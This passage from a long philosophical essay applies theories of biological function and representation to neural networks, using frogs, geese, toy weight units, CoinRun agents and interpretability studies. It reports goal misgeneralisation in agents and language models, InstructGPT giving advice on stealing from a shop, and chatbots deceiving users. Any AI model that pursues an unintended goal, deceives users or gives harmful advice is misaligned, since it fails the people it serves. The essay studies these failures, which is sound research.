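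The account does best on the third requirement, relevance to what interpretability researchers want. They mostly want to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better, and these aims concern how people use a model now. One exception is the detection of deceptive behaviour, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) includes among the field's open problems. A part that helps a chatbot deceive its users contributes to nothing they use the chatbot for, so the part has no deployment function. A safety researcher would still want to know what it does, and could describe it by its causal role in deception.

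A part can also improve a network's performance in training but harm its later use. If careless spelling and factual errors tended to occur together in the training text, pre-training might produce a part that responds to careless spelling by making factual errors more likely, since this improves next-word prediction. If a company then sells the network for answering questions, customers who type carelessly get worse answers. The part is doing what it is for, according to its training history. On the deployment account, it has no function because it doesn't help answer questions, and it isn't malfunctioning because it never helped.

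The deployment account is the better guide to what the company should do here, which is to remove the part. It does not explain why the part is there, but the history does. Given that history, the part will probably come back if the engineers remove it and then continue pre-training on the same text.

### When a part represents something wrongly

Many claims about parts of networks are about what they represent, such as "this feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge". A state does not represent something just because it correlates with it. Landau and Keren (2026) explain why in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, using an argument from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active when there is a dog in view, and also when there is a horse in bad light. The state correlates with "dog, or horse in bad light". If it represented that, its response to the horse would not be an error.

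*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for things on the right. Her visual system still carries as much information about where things are as before, so a measure of information alone does not show that anything is wrong.

Teleological theories of representation use functions to supply the missing standard. The state represents a dog if its function is to indicate dogs, so it misrepresents when a horse in bad light triggers it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, defenders of these theories usually take functions to be selected effects. On this view, training history determines what a part of an AI system represents.

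In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière defend such a view of language models. They are responding to a doubt that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the patterns in their messages and starts replying in their place, though it has never seen a coconut or a tree. Its messages seem to mean something only to the people who read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

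This connection to the world through other people's words is not enough, because it does not yet allow for error. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the *ultimate* functions it acquires by doing so. When human reviewers reward truthful answers, they argue, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements. If it then says something false, it misrepresents the world. The model can have this function without often succeeding at it, just as prey animals may frequently react to predators that are not there because a false alarm harms them much less than missing a real predator.

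They argue more cautiously that pre-training alone can sometimes be enough. Their best case is a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers found internal states that track which pieces are where. Tracking the board is an efficient way to predict the next move, so this is plausibly the states' function. If the states mark a square as black when the moves so far have made it white, they misrepresent the board, even if the predicted move is legal.

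The Othello case works so well because a good prediction there is a legal move, and the board determines which moves are legal. In text about geography, however, "Warsaw" can still be a good prediction after it stops being the correct answer.

Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies the historical approach to word embeddings, which are much simpler. Each embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Mallory starts from the processes that use the embedding and argues that it describes facts about the contexts in which the word appears. Changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they describe. For example, the change from "France" to "Paris" may be roughly the same as the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

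On this view, an embedding can be right about words while the text that produced it is wrong about the world. If the news from Poland hardly spreads, the embedding of "Warsaw" is still accurate, because the word still appears in the same contexts. An embedding would be mistaken if it placed a rare word among contexts where nobody uses it. This does not contradict Coelho Mollo and Millière, since a chatbot may use accurate information about words to say something false about Poland. But any claim of error has to specify which state is wrong and what it is wrong about.

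On the deployment account, a part's function also depends on the product. In a chatbot sold for answering questions, a state that presents Warsaw as the capital misrepresents Poland. If another company used the same weights to imitate old newspapers, the state would be performing its function.

None of these accounts implies that a system can find its own mistakes. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes having content from being able to detect and repair a new error. After training ends, news of the move to Kraków cannot change the model's weights. A search tool could add that news to the conversation, and the model and tool together might then correct an answer that the model alone would get wrong.

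A prior question is whether the network uses a state as a representation at all. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleological theories explain what a state represents within an organisation that already uses such states, but cannot explain how that organisation first arises. If a state in a network correlates with city names, it would beg the question to assume that the rest of the network uses it. Testing that assumption requires changing the state and observing the effect.

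### Observing a part and interfering with it

Researchers usually start by describing the part's activity. They run many inputs through the network and record when the part is active, or train a small separate program, called a probe, to read some property from it. Success shows that the part carries information, perhaps in a form that other parts could use, but as Baker and colleagues stress, it does not show that they do use it. Accidental matches are also more likely in large models. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activity and a target property grows with the model's size.

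The next step is to remove or alter the part and measure what changes. Researchers can set the part's activity to zero, amplify it, or replace it with its activity on a different input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares interpretability with neuroscience, where researchers also intervene in a system to link its parts to particular capacities.

Removing a part can mislead us about its function. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out in 1961 that a radio may howl when a resistor is taken out, but the resistor's function is not to suppress howling. Suppose the activity of a part in a network normally stays between 4.9 and 5.1, and later parts respond to the small variations. Setting the activity to zero gives the later parts a value that never occurred in training, and the resulting errors may reveal little about what the part normally does. Setting it to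 its average of 5 removes the information in the variations and leaves everything else roughly normal.

A part may also matter even if removing it changes little, much as a person can live with one kidney. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found a group of components that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled the whole group, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 per cent, because other components took over the copying.

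The effect of removing a part also depends on what engineers measure afterwards. Suppose they disable the part that responds to careless spelling. The average loss on ordinary text rises from 2.00 to 2.01, and the number of correct answers to 1,000 carelessly typed questions rises from 700 to 760. The part therefore helps the network predict text but makes it worse at answering carelessly typed questions. These results describe the part's present effects but do not yet show why training kept it.

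Researchers can examine checkpoints, copies of the weights that developers save during training, to see when the part appeared and whether its effect was lowering the loss at the time. Better still, they can weaken the part in a checkpoint, as with the three-weight unit, and restart training from there to see whether training strengthens it again.

| Test | What it can show | Theory it bears on |
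|---|---|---|
| Record when the part is active | What information it carries | None by itself |
| Alter the part and measure a chosen capacity | What it contributes to that capacity | Causal role |
| Alter the part and measure the task people use the system for | Whether it helps with that task | Deployment function |
| Follow the part through checkpoints and restart training without it | Which effect built or maintained it | Selected effects |

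### How Claude declines to answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the first two of these tests to a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for some of the model's machinery, with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any given moment. For a single prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features affected which others in producing the answer. Because the substitute is an approximation, they checked these graphs by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

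One of their cases is how the model avoids making things up. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it replies that it can't find a record of him. In the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks a question. If the name is familiar, a group of "known answer" features suppresses them and the model answers. Otherwise they stay active and it declines.

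The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model stopped declining and claimed, fairly consistently, that he plays chess. This establishes the features' causal role, because it shows that the rest of the model responds to them. It is much stronger evidence than the features being active for famous names. Since people use Claude to get accurate answers, the result also supports the claim that the features have a deployment function, which is to let the model answer a question when it can.

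The circuit sometimes fails even when the researchers don't interfere with it. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features even though the model could not name one of his papers.

The features misrepresented something if their function is to indicate that the model can answer, because it could not answer this question. If their function is only to indicate that a name is familiar, they were accurate, and the error was that familiarity alone suppressed the "can't answer" features. The experiment with Batkin fits both readings. The deployment function supports the first, because familiarity is useful to customers only as a sign that an answer is available. But these experiments used the finished model, so they do not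 show which effect training favoured. The researchers also say that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Following a part through training

Researchers have also examined the checkpoints of a much smaller network. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 should give 37. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. At first it got those sums right and nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it abruptly learned the others too.

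By examining the finished network, the researchers found that it treats numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock face. It turns each number into an angle and combines the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so 150 and 37 have the same position, and the network doesn't need a separate step for the subtraction. The network can go round the circle at 56 possible speeds, or frequencies, and it relied on five of them. Removing any of the five made its answers worse, while removing any of the others did no harm.

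The checkpoints showed how this circuit formed. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorised the answers. From then until about pass 9,400, the circular method developed alongside the memorised answers, but the network still did badly on new sums. Over the next 4,600 passes, the memorised answers disappeared and performance on new sums improved sharply. Someone relying on test scores alone would have dated the circuit thousands of passes too late.

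The training criterion included a penalty for large weights. Memorisation and the circular method could both give the right answers to the training sums, but the circular method could do it with smaller weights, which is most likely why training kept it and eroded the memorised answers. The traces of those answers in later checkpoints are vestiges, like the cave fish's eyes. Success on new sums was not part of the criterion, so it cannot explain why training kept the circuit, even if it is the only thing a user cares about.

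### Spandrels in networks

Some features of a network have no function to find. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, is the classic warning against looking for one everywhere. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at a right angle they leave a roughly triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. These spaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on such arches, but mosaics of the evangelists fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the arches around the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of a similar mistake when they divide an animal into traits and invent a benefit for each one.

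The heart's sound is a by-product of this kind, and the idle third weight in the three-weight unit is an even simpler one. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, are harder to classify. One common explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so some neurons have to represent several features. If so, this sharing may be useful because it lets the network represent more features, and training may have favoured it for that reason.

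Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can also come to share a neuron when there are plenty of neurons. The random initial weights may make one neuron respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen both responses. As a rough illustration, suppose each of 100 features starts out strongest on a random one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will do so by chance.

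If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, each response may be a selected effect, because each helped to lower the loss, but it is a by-product that they share a neuron. A researcher who removes the neuron will harm the network's recognition of both, and might conclude that the neuron's function is to detect "cats or cars", a category that plays no part in the network's task. This is one more reason to look for features spread over several neurons instead of treating each neuron as a natural part.

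Retraining the network from several random starts can help tell the two kinds of sharing apart. If cats and cars end up together in only one of 20 runs, the pairing is probably an accident. If it appears in nearly all of them, something in the data or the task favours it, and removing one response while leaving the other may show what that is.

A by-product can acquire a function later, as the spandrels did when the mosaicists decorated them. If a company discovers that an accidental pattern of activity reliably indicates spam and builds a filter that depends on it, the pattern gains the deployment function of detecting spam, even though training did not select it for that.

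## Working out exactly what was selected

A frog darts out its tongue to catch flies, and it will do the same if someone flicks a small pellet past its eyes. Suppose natural selection gave a function to the part of the frog's nervous system that triggers this response. We still have to say what that function is. It could be to detect flies, food, or small, dark, moving things. Responding to the pellet is a mistake if the function is to detect flies or food, but not if it is to detect small, dark, moving things.

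*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes nerve fibres that respond best when a dark object enters the fibre's part of the visual field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Neither changing the lighting nor moving a picture of grass and flowers behind the object affects the response. Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The name describes what the fibres are useful for, but other things that look and move the right way also trigger them, and a frog surrounded by dead flies will starve because the flies don't move.

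### Why the frog's history leaves a choice

The small, dark things that moved near ancestral frogs were mostly flies, and flies were food. A frog that snapped at something small, dark and moving was therefore usually snapping at a fly and at food too, and it got the same meal whichever description we prefer. The fact that frogs also snap at pellets doesn't help us choose. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out that there were no pellets in the circumstances that gave such detectors their function, so selection gives "fly or pellet" no more support than "fly or flying pig".

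Different properties of flies made a difference at different steps. Size, colour and movement explain why the detector responded, since it would not have responded to flies that were pale and motionless. Nutrition explains why responding was useful, since snapping at small, dark, moving things would not have helped any frog if they had been inedible. Being a fly, as opposed to an equally nutritious beetle of the same size, explains neither. The history therefore shows which properties mattered at each step, but we have to decide which step determines the function.

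### Three answers for the frog

Fred Dretske's answer starts from what a signal indicates. In his strict sense, a signal R indicates a state of affairs C only if, given R and the surrounding conditions, C is certain:

P(C | R) = 1.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells in the neighbourhood. If squirrels start ringing them, it no longer does. Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A signal can acquire that function while it is reliable and keep it afterwards, so a representation can be wrong.

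Dretske saw that this does not give a single answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of ocean bacteria with tiny internal magnets, which pull them down towards mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This is an error if the internal magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Similarly, if the frog's signal reliably indicated food in the pond, it also indicated a small, dark, moving thing.

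Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a creature represents a particular thing only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. An animal that learns to find flies by sight, sound and smell has a state that many different stimuli can trigger, and the flies are what those stimuli have in common. Barry Loewer objected that an animal learns only a finite list of stimuli before it dies, so its state might have the function of indicating only that something on the list is present. The proposal also implies that a frog with an inborn detector and no other way to find flies represents nothing in particular. Dretske later required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour, so the original question about inborn detectors remains.

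Ruth Millikan looks instead at what uses the signal, which she calls its *consumer*. For the frog this is the prey-catching system, which fed earlier frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed. On her theory the signal means that there is frog food at that place, so the frog is mistaken about the pellet. The signal could have been unreliable, as long as it was right often enough for the system to benefit. Her theory also rules out the pattern of light on the frog's retina as what the signal means, because frogs were fed by the food and not by the light.

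Artiga argues that the consumer needed the insect to be not only food but also small enough to catch and free of poison, and that both of these further facts help to explain why catching it benefited the animal. The theory therefore has to justify leaving them out of what the signal means. Paul Pietroski raised a different difficulty with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation lets them see red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new brain state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu would walk right up to a group of snorf carrying a red flag.

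Millikan accepts this consequence, but Karen Neander rejects it and ties the content of a perceptual signal to what the mechanism has the function of responding to. On her account, the kimu's state represents red, and the frog's represents something small, dark and moving. Nutritional value cannot trigger a fibre in the eye, so it is not part of what the fibre signals. Neander argues that this account fits the science of perception better, because perception scientists hold that vision represents the visible surfaces of things before anything hidden. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system has not misrepresented the pellet, even though the frog gets nothing to eat.

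Millikan objects to such theories because animals seem to represent things they cannot perceive directly. If only visible features count, it is hard to see how a tortoise could ever think of something as food. Neander's theory can partly avoid this objection because, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, it covers only low-level cognition that does not involve concepts. This limit makes the theory easier to defend for frogs, but it also means the theory offers little help with a state in a language model that is supposed to represent capital cities.

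Neander and Millikan can agree about everything that happened to frogs and about what a frog will do next. We can predict a frog's next snap by asking what sets off its detector, but to explain why frogs still have the detector, we need to ask what they gained from snapping.

### Two inputs that always agree

The same difficulty arises in training, where we can write down the whole history. Take a smaller version of the three-weight unit, with two inputs and the output

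y = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>.

Its makers again want it to reproduce x<sub>1</sub>, and they use the same loss and the same learning rate of 0.5, with both weights starting at 0.1. This time x<sub>2</sub> happens to equal x<sub>1</sub> in every training example.

Since the inputs are equal, the error is (w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> − 1)x<sub>1</sub>, which starts at −0.8x<sub>1</sub>. The slope of the loss is −0.8 for both weights, so one step takes each to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The output is now x<sub>1</sub>, so the error is zero.

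Suppose that x<sub>2</sub> equals −x<sub>1</sub> when people use the unit. The output is then 0.5x<sub>1</sub> − 0.5x<sub>1</sub> = 0, whatever x<sub>1</sub> is. The unit fails completely, even though it made no errors at the end of training and its makers chose the right target. No training example favoured x<sub>1</sub> over x<sub>2</sub>, so training could not have corrected the unit's reliance on x<sub>2</sub>.

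Any two weights that add up to 1 give zero loss in training. The unit's starting weights determine which pair it ends up with, because the two slopes are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount.

| Starting weights | After one step | Output when x<sub>2</sub> = −x<sub>1</sub> | Loss when x<sub>2</sub> = −x<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and −0.4 | 1 and 0 | x<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
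| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 | −x<sub>1</sub> | 2 |

All three units went through the same training with the same errors. Training selected the *sum* of the weights. The difference between the weights is a by-product of their starting values, but it determines how each unit behaves after the distribution shift.

The unit with weights 0 and 1 reproduces x<sub>2</sub> perfectly, but its loss is four times that of the unit that outputs nothing.

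Equal slopes are a special case. Suppose the second input is twice as strong, so that x<sub>2</sub> = 2x<sub>1</sub> throughout training. The slope for w<sub>2</sub> is always twice the slope for w<sub>1</sub>. Starting from 0.1 and 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.2, one step takes the weights to 0.24 and 0.38, again with no error. The second input now supplies 0.76 of the output and the intended one 0.24. The examples still don't determine which input matters, but gradient descent favours the stronger one, a tendency researchers call an inductive bias.

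### Moving the coin

A reinforcement learning agent is a network that chooses actions and receives rewards for their results. When such an agent meets a distribution shift, it may stop doing anything sensible, or it may keep its skills but use them to reach the wrong end. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a case in which the agent gets little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its makers intended. "Goal" here describes only behaviour. The agent need not contain a separate search procedure with its own objective, an arrangement researchers call mesa-optimisation.

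Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a great many and only ever see the coin at the end.

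Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Only the coin had ever earned a reward, so the reward was correct and this was not reward hacking.

An agent that ignores the coin will bump into it fairly often on the way, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. In a later experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and skill at staying alive could plausibly account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, calculating how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. Their agents hit the coin more often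 than this, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

They also varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. When just 2 per cent of levels did, agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

The two-weight unit shows how so few examples can have a large effect. Suppose training continues from weights of 0.5 and 0.5, but x<sub>2</sub> now equals −x<sub>1</sub> in 2 per cent of examples. The unit makes no error on the other 98 per cent, so only the new examples change the weights, and each step reduces the remaining distance to 1 and 0 by 2 per cent. The weights are about 0.93 and 0.07 after 100 steps, and about 0.99 and 0.01 after 200. The average loss started at only 0.01, but nothing opposed the correction, whereas other pressures might oppose it in a larger network.

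Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. We can call this an error only if we know its makers cared about shape and not colour, and nothing in the training mazes showed which mattered to them.

In another game, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. Keys earned no reward themselves, but they were more common than rewards and helped to earn them, which probably made key-collecting easier to learn.

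### What the coin agent was selected for

The agent's network presumably contains a state that makes it head right. During training, this state reliably indicated both that the coin was to the right and that the end of the level was to the right. As with the bacteria, Dretske's theory therefore doesn't determine which of these the state represents. The agent also had no chance to learn several routes to the coin, since the coin was in the same direction in every level.

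On Millikan's theory, the consumer is whatever turns that state into movement. Movement earned a reward only when it ended at the coin, so the state means that the coin is to the right, and it misrepresents the level when the coin is somewhere else. The case is clearer than the frog's because the programmers wrote down exactly what counted as a benefit. But knowing that the state is "supposed" to track the coin would not have helped anyone predict what the agent would do when the coin moved.

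Neander's approach makes the prediction easier. If the network's job was to respond to the layout of the level, the state is accurate in the test levels too, and nothing inside the agent has gone wrong, although the agent still fails by its makers' standard. But this answer depends on knowing which feature of the picture the network responded to, and the original training levels did not separate the possible features.

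"Go to the coin" and "go to the end" fitted all the levels the agent had seen equally well. The programmers' rule distinguished the two, but the difference never affected a reward. The word "misgeneralisation" can therefore mislead, because it can suggest that the agent drew the wrong conclusion from its evidence.

### From games to language models

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They say a model misgeneralises its goal if it could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it perform well. Requiring this capability excludes an agent that misses the coin because it cannot jump high enough.

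One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that went in a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. It did far worse than if it had moved at random. Another agent learned to collect shields in short games full of monsters. In longer games it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned its reward.

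Shah and colleagues found an example in a language model without changing any of its weights. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a dialogue about sums such as j + o − 6. In each, the model asked the user for two unknown values before answering. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. But when a sum had none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question first, which fitted all ten examples, although the instructions told it to answer once it had all the values.

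Their other language model example is less clear. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Perhaps reviewers had seen so few harmful requests that a model following the rule "give an informative answer" would have scored about the same as one following "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told reviewers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers. In that case the model learned what the reviewers rewarded, and the problem was the criterion they used. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

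The same uncertainty affects current chatbots, because more than one training criterion has shaped them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which still uses the coin agent as its illustration, notes that a system's makers can specify its goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly from what they specified.

To tell which of two features was selected, we need training examples in which one appears without the other. Suppose a chatbot gives confident answers even when they are wrong, and its reviewers compared 1,000 pairs of answers. If the more accurate answer was also the more confident one in every pair, the reviewers' choices could not have shown which quality they wanted. If the more confident answer was the less accurate one in 100 of the pairs, and reviewers chose it in 80 of those, they rewarded confidence. The chatbot might behave the same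 way in both cases.

Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Some researchers have argued that large models organise their internal states in increasingly similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that a similarity between models does not show what their states represent. Two-weight units that start from the same weights and train on the same inputs will match exactly, but the match does not show whether they represent x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>. The models may also be less similar than they seemed. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for accidental matches, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained.

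Striking examples are poor evidence of how often current language models misgeneralise a goal. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure. As a better measure, they suggest listing features that stayed fixed in training, varying each one in testing, and counting how many of the changes lead a model to pursue the wrong goal.

### Tests that narrow the answer

The obvious first test is to separate the correlated features and see which one the behaviour follows. Moving the coin showed that the agents were not heading for it, but they might have been heading right, or towards the wall that always stood next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable and changed nothing else in the level. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through.

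They also examined the agent's network, which consisted of an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated the remaining reward. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, while the actor carried on past it.

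| Change | Result | What the result counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Put the coin somewhere else | The agent usually runs to the end | It heads for the coin |
| Make the coin invisible (Shah and colleagues) | The agent earns almost the same reward | It finds the coin by sight |
| Make the end wall permeable | The agent goes through it | It heads for the wall |
| Add or remove the coin in images | The critic's estimates barely change | The critic's estimates depend on the coin |

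The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin during the same training, so we should not expect a single goal to explain everything in even this small network.

One can also test whether a failing agent is pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable its path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". The first probability is a sum over the possible goals R:

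P(path | agent) = Σ<sub>R</sub> P(path | R) × P(R).

They tried this on simulated paths through a grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was above 0.999 if it led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 0.07 if it wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The method requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

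*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason for testing this. Better predictions should help an agent that fails because it predicts the results of its actions badly, but if it predicts them well and evaluates them wrongly, better predictions may make it more effective at reaching the wrong end.

Shah and colleagues discuss training several networks on the same data and asking a person to decide whenever the networks' outputs differ. This would work for the two-weight units that began from different weights, because they give different outputs when x<sub>2</sub> is reversed. It would have been much less useful in CoinRun, where agents that started from different random weights behaved consistently. When the training method favours the unintended feature, the networks may all make the same mistake.

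More varied training is a better remedy if one knows what to vary. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents that had trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in a test level. Results were less encouraging in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents continued to rely on the cheese's usual location until the area was quite large.

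None of the changes in the table distinguishes "go right" from "go away from the start", because the character always starts at the far left. One could reverse a level so that the character starts on the right. If the agent then ran left, "go right" would be wrong. But if it got stuck, we would learn little about its goal, because the reversed pictures might have been too unfamiliar.

These tests also concern what the finished agent responds to, not what training selected it for. An engineer can read the two-weight unit's weights and know what it will do with any input. She still cannot say that training selected it for x<sub>1</sub> rather than x<sub>2</sub>, because the loss never depended on the difference. Retraining it on inputs that diverge would not settle the question for the original unit, because the new version would have a different history. The most precise true statement about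 the original is that training selected it for reproducing a value that both inputs shared.

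## Judging whether an action fits its circumstances

We can know what selection or training favoured without knowing whether a particular action suits its circumstances. The greylag goose nests on the ground, and an egg sometimes ends up outside the nest. The goose stretches out her neck, puts her beak over the egg and rolls it back with the underside of the beak. Eggs do not roll straight, so she also moves her beak from side to side to keep the egg from slipping.

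In *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen studied how a goose rolls an egg back to her nest. If someone takes the egg away partway through, she keeps drawing her head back to the nest, but her beak stops moving from side to side. The pull towards the nest is the "instinctive behaviour pattern" of the title. A taxis is a movement that a stimulus steers, and here the slipping egg steers the beak from side to side.

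### History, control and luck

The pull and the sideways corrections are both fitted actions, because some process matched each of them to its circumstances. Past selection matched the pull. An egg under the beak at the start of the movement was nearly always still there at the end, so geese that simply completed the movement got their eggs back. Present feedback matches each correction to the way the egg is slipping at that moment. The goose inherits the ability to make these corrections, but selection could not have determined in advance whether a particular egg would slip left or right.

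A goose that keeps pulling after the egg has vanished is not malfunctioning, because eggs do not vanish halfway to the nest in Normal conditions. The same movement can also succeed at one thing and fail at another. Müller notes in *The Foundations of Cognition* that geese treat a surprising variety of objects as eggs. If a goose steers a ball safely into her nest, her corrections fit the ball's movement, but the ball will never hatch. We therefore have to say which outcome we are judging before we ask whether the action fits.

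An egg might also roll into the nest because the goose happened to brush against it on a slope. This would be luck, because nothing matched her movement to the egg's position.

A single success by an AI system can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a customer asks the travel company's assistant for the cheapest fare to Rome, and it correctly answers €89. It may have looked up the fare, repeated one that was common in its training text, or produced a plausible number that happened to be right. The company could change the fare to €94 in a test copy of its database and ask the question 20 times. An assistant that looks up fares will answer €94. If the answers range from €60 to €120, the original success was probably luck. If the assistant answers €89 every time, it probably learned the old fare in training, but the company should check that this fare appeared in the training text, because a network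 can also end up with a fixed answer by accident.

### Persistence and plasticity

The goose's corrections look goal-directed, while the pull looks more like a routine that runs to its end. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers and biologists tried to define goal-directedness by features of behaviour like these. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) takes Ernest Nagel's version as its main example. For Nagel, a goal-directed system shows *plasticity* if it can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence* if its parts compensate for disturbances to keep it on course.

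The ball in a bowl seems to meet both criteria, which is why Nagel added his further condition. Okasha thinks no version of this approach has succeeded. The approach has to exclude the ball, pick out one end as *the* goal, and allow for unreachable goals. For example, a salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up and cannot supply any feedback. The criteria also fit people badly, since we often abandon a goal after one attempt.

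Flexible behaviour can also come from a very simple rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the ground before setting off. According to experiments that Okasha describes, the spider turns one way or the other depending on whether it can see horizontal lines at that moment, and doesn't plan the route. The rule works because of how the spider's surroundings are usually arranged, so the detour depends on history as well as present control.

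The goal of a behaviour may also differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day to keep the light around them roughly constant, as experimenters can confirm with lamps. Larry Wright concluded that constant light was the goal of this behaviour, while its function was to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but the goal and the function would still be different. If someone shines a lamp into the water at night, the plankton can hold the light constant without being any safer.

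MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give the behavioural approach a mathematical form. Their measure depends on how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is pursuing a given goal. Take a mouse that has to turn left or right at each junction of a maze, where one turn leads towards some cheese. For this simple case, the measure is the average of

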